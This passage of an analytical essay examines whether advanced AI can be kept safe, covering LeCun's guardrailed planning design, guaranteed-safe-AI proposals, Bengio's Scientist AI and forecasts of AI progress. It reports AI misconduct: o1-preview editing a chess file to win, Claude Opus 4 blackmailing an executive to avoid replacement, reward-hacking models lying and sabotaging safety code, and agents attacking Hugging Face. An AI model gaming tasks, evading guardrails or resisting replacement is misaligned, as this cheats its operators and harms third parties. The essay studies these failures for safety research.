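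A general-purpose system has none of these protections. In early 2025 Palisade Research asked language models to beat Stockfish and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 per cent of its games, for example by editing the file that stored the pieces' positions. It was much worse at chess than Stockfish but much less safe, because it could act outside the board. The safety of LeCun's $30 chess gadget is therefore very weak evidence that a machine that beats people at everything could be safe.

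### How LeCun's machine would work

LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that plans by predicting the results of its actions. It works in a loop:

1. A perception module turns sensor readings into a description of the current state of the world, s₀.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. The world model predicts the states that would follow.
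4. A cost module gives each predicted state a score, with higher scores for worse states, and adds them up.
5. The actor adjusts the actions to lower the total, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until it finds a cheap plan.
6. The machine carries out the first action or two, looks at the world again and starts over.

Two more modules support the loop. A short-term memory stores states and their costs, and a configurator sets up the other modules for the task at hand. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* explains that each module can calculate how a small change in its input would change its output. The actor can therefore work out which way to adjust an action instead of trying changes at random.

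Control engineers have planned this way since the 1950s and call it model-predictive control. LeCun's main addition is that the machine learns its world model, and part of its cost module, from data.

The cost module has a fixed part, the intrinsic cost, and a learned part, the critic. The intrinsic cost contains basic drives such as avoiding damage, keeping the battery charged and exploring. One of LeCun's examples is a high cost "when wielding dangerous tools". The critic estimates the future intrinsic cost, because predicting every step far ahead would take too much computing. LeCun says learning must never alter the intrinsic cost, or the machine's behaviour could drift.

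The 2022 paper spends little time on safety. By March 2024, when he lectured at Harvard, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, had added guardrails, which apply to every state the machine predicts and at every level of its planning. The planning problem then looks like this:

- choose actions a₀, a₁, …, a₍T−1₎ to minimise C(s₁) + C(s₂) + … + C(s_T)
- where the world model predicts each state from the one before: s₍t+1₎ = Pred(s_t, a_t)
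- and every guardrail i holds in every predicted state: gᵢ(s_t) ≥ 0

This version is stricter than the one in LeCun's slides, where guardrails are extra costs that the planner adds to the others. He promised TIME that the machine would be unable to break its guardrails. An extra cost can't guarantee that, because a planner will accept it if the reward is large enough.

### A robot with a knife

Suppose a household robot has to carry a bread knife across a kitchen where a child is standing. It is designed to minimise the time it takes, but a guardrail requires it to keep the blade at least half a metre from any person.

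| Plan | Seconds | Closest predicted distance from blade to child |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight across | 4 | 0.3 metres |
| Walk round the table | 7 | 0.8 metres |
| Put the knife down until the child leaves | 60 | not applicable |

With a strict guardrail, the planner rejects the straight path and the robot walks round the table. Suppose instead that the guardrail only adds a penalty of 10 points per metre of shortfall. The straight path falls short by 0.2 metres, so its total is 4 + 2 = 6 points. That is less than the 7 for walking round the table, so the robot takes the knife past the child. The engineers would need a penalty of more than 15 points per metre to prevent this.

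In the 2022 design, the configurator also sets the weight of each intrinsic cost. A cost with a weight of zero would have no effect, even if the cost itself were unchanged, so engineers would have to keep the weights of guardrails fixed as well. The design also lets the robot turn practised plans into habits, which it performs without using the world model or the costs. Engineers would have to check those habits against the guardrails separately.

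Even if they do all this properly, the plan can fail because the world model makes a wrong prediction. If it predicts that the child will stand still but the child runs to the robot for a hug, the blade ends up 10 centimetres from the child's face, even though every predicted state satisfied the guardrail.

Frequent replanning helps, because a child running at two metres a second moves only 20 centimetres in a tenth of a second. In LeCun's slides, the machine can also plan for the worst case. But the child could run 14 metres in the seven seconds it takes to walk round the table, so a robot that planned for the worst case would never pick up a knife while a child was in the house.

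The plan can also fail, even with perfect predictions, if somebody writes the guardrail badly. Suppose the rule is "while the robot is holding a knife, the blade must stay at least half a metre from any person". The robot could throw the knife over the child's head onto the worktop. This takes two seconds and satisfies the rule, because the robot is no longer holding the knife when the blade passes the child. A planner looks for the plan that takes the least effort within its rules, so it will tend to find any gap that makes the task easier.

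An engineer who saw this happen, ideally in a simulation, would add a rule about throwing. Adding rules this way works while people can survive the robot's mistakes, but a planner much cleverer than its engineers would find many more gaps in the rules.

### Can guardrails be like laws?

LeCun told TIME that designing guardrails is easier than people think, because it is "somewhat similar to designing laws for people". The comparison is partly reassuring, since societies manage even though legislators have never written a perfect law.

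But people also look for gaps in laws. When England taxed houses by their number of windows in 1696, owners bricked some of them up. Parliament could tolerate that. Courts can also interpret a badly written law by asking what it was for, and police can stop somebody who breaks it. Laws work because the people who enforce them are collectively more powerful than almost anybody who breaks them, but they might not be more powerful than a superintelligence. LeCun would answer that the machine won't want to break its rules because they are part of what it wants, which makes it essential to specify the right rules.

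Crest Africa quotes LeCun naming "submission to humans" and "empathy" as essential guardrails. A person's distance from a blade is easy to specify, but nobody has a formula for submission or empathy. In his 2022 paper, LeCun suggests building in drives to enjoy people's praise and to find their pain unpleasant, but the machine would need some way to recognise praise and pain.

Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, argued in 2023 that LeCun's design leaves the hardest problem unsolved. Curiosity and hunger, two of the drives LeCun suggested, would give the machine reasons to gather resources and resist shutdown. The social drives are supposed to counteract this. The obvious way to build them is to have people label recordings of good and bad interactions, train a network to reproduce the labels, and freeze that network inside the intrinsic cost.

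Byrnes pointed out that a machine trying to get a high score from that network could strap people to beds and give them heroin, which might make them very grateful. It might also find that videos with a certain odd texture score even higher than happy people do. Researchers call inputs like these videos adversarial examples. They usually come from an attacker, but here the machine's own planner would search for them.

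The critic has the same weakness. It learns from experience to estimate future costs, and a very capable machine could consider actions unlike anything in that experience. If the critic wrongly gives one of those actions a low cost, the planner will favour it. Freezing the intrinsic cost doesn't solve this, because the critic has to keep learning.

*H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, a reply to Byrnes, proposes changes to LeCun's architecture that might fix these problems. It also argues that the design is worth studying even if nobody ever uses it, because researchers need practice at finding faults in safety proposals, including ones that AI will write.

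### What the robots have done so far

Researchers have started to test guardrails on real machines. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025), a robot arm had to handle an open bag of Skittles without spilling any. The researchers recorded 1,300 attempts, including 150 demonstrations of deliberate spills, and labelled the failures by hand, so they didn't need to write an equation for spilling. The robot's world model learned from these recordings, and a filter intervened when an action looked likely to lead to a spill. The filter worked whether a person or another AI program was steering the robot. So engineers can make a guardrail from examples, at least when the harm is easy to see and it is acceptable to cause it many times to collect data.

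A safety filter that relies on a world model's predictions can fail in unfamiliar scenes. In one such scene in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (2025), the model predicted that the robot would jump instantly from danger to safety, which is impossible, so the filter did not intervene. *When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes comparing each prediction with what the sensors show next, and making the filter more cautious as the errors grow. This is a sensible repair, but it depends on small errors appearing before a fatal one.

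The closest test of LeCun's design is *JEPA-Shield* (Kim, Yuceel and colleagues, 2026), in which simulated vehicles learned to park using images. Their world model is a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, the type LeCun favours. It predicts an abstract description of the next scene, leaving out detail such as individual pixels. The vehicles had to avoid obstacles, stay inside the parking area and, if towing a trailer, avoid jackknifing.

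To allow for wrong predictions, the researchers measured the model's errors. They ran it on N recorded trips that it had not trained on and noted its largest error on each, adjusted for scale. They chose an acceptable probability of being wrong, α, and took the error ranked (N + 1)(1 − α) from the bottom, rounding up. With 99 trips and α at 5 per cent, that is the 95th smallest error. They then drew a margin of that size around every predicted path. The vehicle could follow a path only while it could still stop with the whole margin clear of obstacles.

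Without this shield, the tractor-trailer did something unsafe in 34.4 per cent of trials. With it, Kim and colleagues saw no violations in 288 trials across three parking tasks. By the 3/T rule for engine tests, the true violation rate could still be about 1 per cent. Their mathematical guarantee assumes that new trips resemble the recorded ones and that the obstacles stay still, so it would not cover the child who runs across the kitchen. It also covers only a single plan, whereas a planner compares many and picks the one that looks best.

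That choice matters because the plan that looks best may be the one the model is most wrong about. *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?* (2026) found that standard planners using published world models can choose plans that the models wrongly predict will work, and that the models can't detect such plans. This is very close to Byrnes's objection, though the systems tested are far too weak to be dangerous.

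The abstraction that LeCun values creates another difficulty. He told Manyika that a good representation "eliminates the details you cannot predict", but some of those details may matter for safety. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) points out that if a safe situation and an unsafe one get the same description, a filter must allow both or refuse both. Of the paper's three designs, the one that refused the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals added a separate network, trained only on safety labels, next to the world model. Deliberate attacks on world models also look treatable. In *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models*, Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues (2026) made four families of world models considerably harder to fool by training the part that interprets images on adversarial examples.

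All this is ordinary engineering of the kind LeCun predicts, and it is going fairly well. The tasks so far have been parking and handling sweets, where a person can specify exactly what counts as a failure.

### Does mathematics rule out control?

Some researchers think no amount of engineering will be enough. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (2021), Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued that nobody can write a program that reliably detects whether another program will harm people. Their proof uses Alan Turing's 1936 result on the halting problem, which showed that no program can tell, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop or run for ever.

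Suppose somebody claims to have a perfect harm detector. Take any program T and any input I, and write a new program that does two things:

1. run T on I
2. then harm people.

If T itself is harmless, the new program harms people only if T eventually stops. You could therefore use the harm detector to find out whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can determine this for every program, so a perfect harm detector can't exist.

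The proof is sound, but it concerns a detector that must judge every possible program. Engineers can instead build a program that they know how to check. The Linux operating system, for example, lets users load small programs into its core only if a checker can prove that they will finish and stay within their own memory. Turing's theorem doesn't prevent this, because the checker can reject good programs that it can't prove are good. Programmers then rewrite them.

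Alfonseca's argument has some force against the idea of a safe superintelligence that writes and runs its own programs. Such a system would have to limit itself to programs it could check, and we don't know how much ability it would lose as a result.

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has collected a wider set of arguments in *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024). One is that we can't predict what a cleverer agent will do, because we would have to be as clever as it is. This is true of individual actions, but safety doesn't require us to predict those. For example, we can predict that the chess engine Stockfish will make a legal move without knowing which one it will choose.

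He also argues that a superintelligence would have to stay safe forever, and that any constant chance of disaster, however small, eventually adds up to near certainty. But the chance need not stay constant, and if it falls fast enough, the total risk stays small however long the machine runs.

Yampolskiy's impossibility arguments mostly rule out perfect control, which aviation doesn't have either. He has a stronger case when he says that nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence, and that those who want to build one should have to show that it can be controlled.

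### Guaranteed safe AI

If engineers can avoid the impossibility proofs by building only what they can check, the obvious next step is to work out how to check an AI. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, who include Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, describe three things that this would need:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
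- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
- a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification in that world model, or that the chance of breaking it is below some limit.

The AI itself could be a huge network that nobody understands, because people would need to trust only the three parts. Checking a proof is usually much easier than finding it. In LeCun's plan, the kitchen robot's world model is a network that learned from data, and the robot acts on whatever the model predicts. Dalrymple and his co-authors also want people to be able to inspect the model and know how wrong it might be. Kim and colleagues' shield is a modest step in this direction because it quantifies how often the model's errors will exceed the margin.

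Critics mostly doubt the world model and the specification. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argued that mathematicians can prove things about symbols, and that a proof about the physical world is only as good as the match between the symbols and the world. For example, nobody can write equations for everything a new DNA sequence might do inside a human body.

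A correct proof about software can still fail to protect a computer if the hardware does not behave as the proof assumes. Such proofs normally assume that memory keeps whatever the program stores in it. In 2014 researchers showed that a program could flip bits in one row of a memory chip by repeatedly reading a neighbouring row. Attackers could use this trick, called Rowhammer, to take over a computer. A superintelligence looking for a way round its restraints would presumably be good at finding false assumptions like this one.

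Supporters reply that a model can be cautious without being complete. A bridge engineer designs for a heavier load than any that will cross, without predicting the path of every lorry. This works well when one number, such as weight, captures most of the danger. It is much harder for an AI that gives people advice, because nobody knows how to put an upper limit on what a conversation might lead somebody to do.

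The British government has paid for the most ambitious attempt. Its Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set up the Safeguarded AI programme in 2024 with £59 million and put Dalrymple in charge. Bengio joined as scientific director. ARIA planned to build a "gatekeeper", an AI that would check what other AI systems proposed to do in a particular job, such as balancing an electricity grid, and let through only what it could show to be safe. In late 2025 ARIA dropped its plan to fund a new organisation to do the machine learning, and concentrated on mathematical tools for writing specifications and checking proofs.

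These tools could be very useful for power grids and for software, where engineers already know what they want to guarantee. But proving that a grid controller keeps the voltage within limits is far from proving that a general-purpose superintelligence is safe, and no one has a schedule for getting from one to the other.

### An AI that only predicts

LeCun's design has a world model, cost functions and an actor. Bengio wants to keep the world model and leave out the actor. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI" that would explain observations and answer questions but have no goals of its own, and therefore no reason to resist shutdown. In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero to build it, with about $30 million from donors.

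A Scientist AI would come up with theories that might explain the data and give each a probability. When asked a question, it would combine their answers. It would treat a sentence in its training data as evidence that somebody wrote it, without assuming it was true. Bengio hopes that a machine that only tries to explain people will not pick up their goals and lies, as an LLM that learns to imitate them may.

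He would also use it as a guardrail for other AI systems. Before an agent acted, the Scientist AI would estimate the chance of serious harm and block the action if the chance was too high. Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues had worked out some of the mathematics in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Say the machine has three theories about what an action would do:

| Theory | Probability that the theory is true | Chance of disaster if it is |
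|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 0 |
| B | 9% | 0 |
| C | 1% | 50% |

The average chance of disaster is 0.5 per cent, so a guardrail with a limit of 1 per cent would allow the action. But if theory C is right, the real chance is 50 per cent. The paper therefore suggests judging the action by the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible, and proves that under certain conditions this is unlikely to understate the danger.

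The developer has to decide how plausible a theory must be for the guardrail to consider it. If the developer ignores theories less than a tenth as likely as the favourite, theory C drops out and the guardrail allows the action. If the developer keeps every theory, one will nearly always predict disaster, so the agent can do almost nothing. The researchers found this trade-off between caution and usefulness when they tested the idea on a toy problem in which an agent chooses between options that might explode. The proofs also assume that one of the machine's theories is correct, which is a strong assumption when the theories have to describe the entire world.

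Many people doubt that a machine without goals would be useful enough. Customers want software that books the flight, and an AI that estimates the probability of a good flight is a poor substitute. A short program could also easily turn the Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it which next step would be most likely to make its owner rich and carrying out that step. Bengio would forbid such uses, but then safety depends on controlling the users as well as the design.

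A Scientist AI acting as a guardrail also has to understand the consequences of an agent's actions about as well as the agent does. LawZero would therefore have to keep up with the largest companies in the world on a much smaller budget.

### Would anybody choose the safe design?

LeCun's approach has the same problem with competition. Language Log reproduces the abstract of the paper on V-JEPA 2, a world model from his group at Meta. The model learned from more than a million hours of video, and then from less than 62 hours of robot recordings. It could then pick up and put down objects in two laboratories where the researchers had collected no data. This is an impressive way to learn, but companies can already buy LLM agents that write software, and most of them have more use for those than for a robot arm that moves objects.

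AMI Labs, LeCun's company, is aiming at factories, robots, wearable devices and health care. At the VivaTech conference in June 2026, he said of much more intelligent machines, "It's not going to happen next year," according to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). If someone else builds a dangerous system out of LLMs before LeCun's design is ready, the guardrails in his design will not help.

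Safety doesn't always reduce performance. In Kim and colleagues' tractor-trailer task, the shield raised the share of successful parkings from 60.4 to 82.3 per cent, because a collision also counts as a failure to park. This result illustrates LeCun's point that a better turbojet is also a safer one.

Results for LLM agents are less encouraging. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) tested agents that consulted a world model's predictions before acting. Relying more heavily on the predictions did not consistently make the agents safer. The strictest version gave useful protection in some settings, but it cost substantially more to run and could reduce the number of tasks the agents finished.

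The difference may be in the tasks. A car that crashes while parking has failed at its task, but a stolen password often helps an agent finish its job, as OpenAI found out in July. Market pressure will make AI safer where harm also spoils the product, but it will work against safety where breaking a rule gets the job done faster. A plane crash harms the airline's own customers, whereas most of the people a rogue agent might hurt are not customers.

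### Repairing the models that already exist

If customers keep choosing LLMs, developers will have to make LLMs safe. LeCun argues in his 2024 slides that they can't. If each token has a probability e of taking an answer outside the set of correct ones, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of one in 1,000, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be right 37 per cent of the time, and much longer answers would almost always be wrong.

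The formula is a poor argument that LLMs can't be controlled, because it assumes that errors are independent and that a model can never recover from one. Current models often correct mistakes partway through their reasoning, so long answers are much better than it predicts.

There is now direct evidence that developers can remove particular kinds of bad behaviour. In 2025 Anthropic tested models in a made-up company where they learned that an executive planned to replace them and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in up to 96 per cent of runs. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Anthropic reported that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5 had blackmailed anybody in this test.

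Training a model on good behaviour in situations much like the test lowered its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the training examples also explained the reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to 3 per cent. Other training that was very unlike the test worked about as well, which makes it less likely that the models had simply memorised the right answer to one famous scenario, though they may still have recognised that it was a test.

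In an earlier experiment, from November 2025, Anthropic's researchers let a model learn to cheat on programming tasks and found that it also started to lie about its goals and sabotage code meant for safety research. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but not when it worked as an agent. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it cheated as much as before, but its other misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90 per cent. This was apparently because the model no longer learned to connect cheating with bad behaviour in general.

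This resembles the water-tank test that investigators used to find out why the Comet broke up. The researchers reproduced a failure, found a likely mechanism and changed the process that caused it, without hurting anybody. LeCun's opponents should give this some weight, because the work was done on LLMs, which he considers hopeless.

Yet eight months later OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, after training had rewarded them for elaborate cheating. A published remedy helps only if developers use it and it still works on a larger model with harder tasks. The mixed test results for GPT-6.2 Astra, after months of repairs, suggest that OpenAI's engineers are roughly keeping up with the models they build. Those models are still much less capable than the ones LeCun and his critics are arguing about.

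## Can safety work begin before the design exists?

LeCun thinks that work on today's LLMs does little to make those future machines safe. His charge that alarm is premature comes down to a short argument:

1. Safety work needs a design to work on.
2. Nobody has a design for human-level AI.
3. So safety work on human-level AI is empty for now.

His critics can answer by finding safety work that succeeded without a design, or by showing that LLMs are already an early version of the design.

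### Dangers that people studied in advance

In the summer of 1942 the physicist Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the nitrogen in the air, and Hans Bethe soon ruled this out. Nobody had yet produced a nuclear chain reaction, and Los Alamos didn't choose the design of the bomb it tested in 1945 until 1944. The physicists could start early because the answer depended on how nitrogen nuclei behave and how fast hot gas loses energy, and hardly at all on the bomb's design.

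Their methods could also fail, because a calculation made in advance can include only the reactions that somebody has thought of. In 1954 Los Alamos expected a hydrogen bomb called Castle Bravo to yield about 6 megatons. It yielded 15, because the designers had assumed that one form of lithium in the fuel would contribute almost nothing. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

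Biologists also started early on planetary protection, the effort to keep spacecraft from carrying microbes between worlds. After the first satellite flew in 1957, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg warned that probes might infect other planets and ruin the search for life there. Scientists had drawn up a first international code by the end of 1958, before any spacecraft had reached the Moon. NASA later baked its two Viking landers for more than a day at over 110°C before sending them to Mars. Lederberg needed to know what kills bacteria, and he could learn that without knowing what a lander would look like. But when NASA's early Ranger probes to the Moon kept failing, a review board suspected that heat sterilization had damaged their parts.

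The Asilomar meeting of 1975, which Ng approves of, is weaker evidence against LeCun, because the biologists did their safety work after the first design but before wide use, which is when LeCun wants AI researchers to do theirs. Biologists had been joining DNA from different organisms for about three years, though only a few laboratories could use the technique. They matched the containment to the estimated risk of each experiment and proposed working with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. Most of the dangers they feared did not appear, and American officials relaxed the rules within a few years. The first medicine made with the technique, human insulin, went on sale in 1982.

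Early worry about nanotechnology achieved much less. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler described molecular machines that could copy themselves and warned that runaway copies might consume all life, a scenario known as "grey goo". By 2000 his Foresight Institute had published safety guidelines, and the computer scientist Bill Joy was urging people to give up some kinds of research. In 2004 Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering found no evidence that such machines would be possible in the foreseeable future. Drexler wrote the same year that manufacturers would not need self-copying machines. Nobody has built one, and the health questions nanotechnology did raise were about inhaling tiny particles.

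Teller and Lederberg could measure nitrogen and bacteria, but the people who worried about grey goo had no part of the machine to test, so they couldn't learn whether a precaution would work. In 2010, worry about superintelligence looked a lot like worry about grey goo.

### What early AI safety work achieved

Some early safety work proved extremely useful. Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and colleagues wanted a way to train AI on goals that nobody can write down as a formula. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), they taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of short video clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. About 900 answers were enough. Five years later, OpenAI used the method on its language model GPT-3. People preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained this way to those of the original GPT-3,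 which had 175 billion.

Developers later used the same method to train ChatGPT. Ng praised developers for cutting toxic text by teaching models to follow instructions. Safety researchers had worked out that technique on simulated robots, before any chatbot was capable enough to need it. The technique also did harm. It made chatbots good enough to sell, which sped up the race to build better ones, and it taught them to flatter people, since people prefer flattering answers.

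Other early work described a problem without solving it. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues imagined a cleaning robot that earns a reward when it sees no mess, so it covers its eyes. Ten years later, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to find out how to fool a scorer.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's mathematical work has helped least with today's models. It studied idealised agents that reason about their own program and pursue a written-out goal, but nobody writes out an LLM's goals. *Corrigibility* (2015), one of the institute's papers, did give researchers a word for an AI's willingness to let people correct it, and showed why several obvious ways to instil it fail. In 2024 the institute said it would put public persuasion ahead of technical research, which it no longer expected to succeed in time.

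LeCun is thus partly right, because the researchers who did the most useful work had something to experiment on. But a simulated robot was enough, even though it was very different from ChatGPT.

### How long the work takes, and how long there is

Stuart Russell gives the best-known argument for starting early in *Human Compatible* (2019). If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he writes, nobody would wait until 2068 to start work on the problem, because nobody could say in advance how long a solution would take. He also revises Ng's joke about overpopulation on Mars. Because people are already spending enormous sums on making AI more capable, he compares the situation to planning to move everyone to Mars without considering what they will breathe.

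LeCun could reply that astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, whereas nobody can do the same for superintelligence. This is a fair objection to the certainty in Russell's example, but a weaker one to his point about time, since an uncertain date could be near. People can also practise on a harmless asteroid, as NASA did in September 2022 when it crashed a spacecraft into Dimorphos and shortened its orbit by about half an hour.

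The argument can be put in numbers. Let G be the number of years between the first working design and use that could do great harm. Let S be the number of years that safety work takes once there is a design. Waiting for the design is safe only if G is greater than S. If researchers start E years early, and a year of early work is worth a fraction f of a year with the design in hand, the condition becomes:

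G + fE > S

Suppose safety takes 15 years and the gap is only 5. Early work then has to make up 10 years.

| Value of a year of early work, compared with a year with the design | Head start needed |
|---|---|
| One half | 20 years |
| One quarter | 40 years |
| One tenth | 100 years |
| Nothing | No head start is long enough |

The less useful it is to do safety work before the design exists, the earlier people have to start. But if this early work is useless, they can only get more time for safety work by delaying deployment. So someone who agrees with LeCun that early work is useless, but expects little time between design and deployment, should want a slower rollout.

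The jet engine did not meet the condition. Whittle applied for his patent in 1930 and the Comet carried its first paying passengers in 1952, so engineers had 22 years to make it safe, or 13 counting from the first turbojet flight. Comets then broke up, and by Boeing's count American jets got below two fatal accidents per million departures only at the end of the 1960s, almost 40 years after the patent. That was more than 15 years after the Comet entered service, and in the meantime airlines flew jets that were still dangerous and learned from the crashes. LeCun might say that safety work has to happen this way, since engineers learn most from use. If so, no technology meets the condition, and waiting for the design is acceptable only where people can survive the failures.

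AI developers have had much less time. Google researchers published the transformer, the network design behind LLMs, in June 2017, and ChatGPT appeared five and a half years later. OpenAI announced and released its first model trained to reason at length on the same day in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open-weight rival just over four months later. LeCun told Manyika that speech recognition switched to neural networks within 18 months of the first papers. He finds fast copying reassuring because it stops anyone getting far ahead, but it also shortens the time between a design's invention and its wide use.

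Narayanan and Kapoor would put the gap at decades, because hospitals and courts adopt new tools slowly. That delay leaves time to prevent harm done by customers, but not an accident like July's, which happened while OpenAI was still testing the agents internally.

Nobody knows S for AI. Models still cheat on their rewards after ten years of research, though few people worked on the problem for most of that time. Effort is now growing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the working time its researchers documented on safety rose by 77 per cent between January and September, and that growth sped up after the attack on Hugging Face. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) reports that Rachel Steratore of the research organisation RAND thinks now is the time to prepare for AI that builds its own successors.

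### Are LLMs already the design?

LeCun says that LLMs lack lasting memory, reasoning, planning and an understanding of the physical world. He also objects that they use a fixed amount of computation for every answer, as Digital Watch reported in July 2025. The amount is roughly fixed for each token, but models now write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so they use more computation on harder questions. In New Delhi in February 2026, he added that agents "cannot exist" without predicting the consequences of their actions, which he says LLMs cannot do (Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*).

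LeCun has made enough specific claims to have a track record. He made one in a January 2022 interview with Lex Fridman and two in a 2024 interview with TIME. The Digital Speaker's *The AI Revolution Is Already Obsolete, Says Yann LeCun* reports his early 2025 forecast about what will replace LLMs.

| Date | LeCun's claim | Record by the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | No model trained on text, not even a "GPT-5000", will learn that an object moves when somebody pushes the table under it | Wrong: chatbots could answer this within about a year |
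| January 2024 | LLMs can't invent new things | Wrong for mathematics, open in most other fields |
| January 2024 | LLMs can't plan anything they have not been trained on | Hard to sustain for software, open elsewhere |
| Early 2025 | Within five years nobody sensible will use LLMs as the foundation of AI | Not yet due, though companies have gone the other way so far |
| February 2026 | Agents can't exist without a model that predicts consequences, which LLMs lack | Agents exist, and often fail |
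| February and October 2026 | No robot matches a cat, and no car can drive itself everywhere | Right so far |

He has a poor record of judging what LLMs can do with language, code and symbols, but a good one on what machines can do with their hands. He has adjusted his views. In Seoul in October he said that AI only replays what humanity already knows, "except" in mathematics and software development, as 박 reports. In June he had conceded that building better language models could be one path to more intelligent systems, though "kind of a slow way", according to Observer. Having conceded that, he can't also call it a dead end.

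His arithmetic about the four-year-old has changed too. In 2024 the child had taken in over 50 times as much data as LLM. CafeF's *Lấy ví dụ về một đứa trẻ 4 tuổi, “Bố già AI* gives the version he was using in late November 2026, in which an LLM trains on 20 to 30 trillion tokens of about three bytes each, or something like 10¹⁴ bytes. He now puts the flow through the optic nerve at 2 megabytes a second, a tenth of his earlier figure:

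16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 million bytes ≈ 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes

The child and the LLM now come out about equal in the quantity of data. LeCun still concludes that training on text alone will never produce human-level AI, but the quantity of data no longer supports that conclusion. His argument now depends on the claim that sight teaches something that text leaves out. That claim may well be true, but the argument applies less to the leading models each year, because their developers now train them on images and on trial and error as well as on text.

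### What the models can do

The most striking result is a reported proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers and perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. In late November 2026 Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #196*, reported that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge had proved it. The proof first ran to 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Anthropic then used Claude to cut it to 76,000. Mowshowitz is a commentator, and mathematicians will want to check that the formal statement really is the Riemann Hypothesis. LeCun told an audience in April that LLMs "fool us into thinking they are smart" by manipulating language (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)). If the formal statement is correct, that explanation for why people overrate LLMs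 does not apply here, because a proof checker rejects false steps however fluent the writing is.

Agents do less well at ordinary research work. OpenAI estimates that between March and October, the share of research tasks its agents could complete rose from 23 to 46 per cent for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. The agents succeeded in 79 per cent of attempts at monitoring a training run, but only 25 per cent of attempts at writing the code that runs a finished model. OpenAI says people remain central to the work.

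Such figures make the technology writer Ramez Naam pessimistic about how fast AI is advancing. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the task takes people. At 80 per cent success, METR's chart reached four hours in early 2026. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates that on real work, models reach that success rate only on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Estimates based on the newest models' benchmark scores are 33 and 41 times as long.

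A 33-fold gap is about five doublings. The task lengths on METR's chart have doubled every four months, and if agents improved as fast at real work, they would reach today's benchmark estimates in about 20 months. Naam expects this to take much longer, because OpenAI's figure for real work grew far more slowly than METR's between June and October. But he uses a demanding success rate. A researcher who can check an agent's work quickly may accept one that succeeds half the time, and by that standard OpenAI's agents can already handle tasks of roughly two to four hours.

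The chart has other weaknesses. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) measured how long people take on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Models therefore moved quickly through that range without improving much. Above 30 minutes, each doubling of the time horizon reflects a real gain of about the same size, so the recent part of the trend is better evidence of improvement than the early part.

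Models are weakest where nobody can check the answer automatically. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, reported new results that included longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) says that progress continued on tasks with checkable answers, but that METR's staff found none of the evaluations AI designed for them useful and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, results that did not surprise Kapoor.

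### Is AI speeding up its own development?

This weakness in judgement matters because the fastest forecasts assume that AI will soon take over AI research. METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic and concluded that the company's models were improving about twice as fast on well-defined tasks in October 2026 as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times and attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to help from AI itself, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence because a speed-up for one person doesn't mean an equal speed-up for the company.

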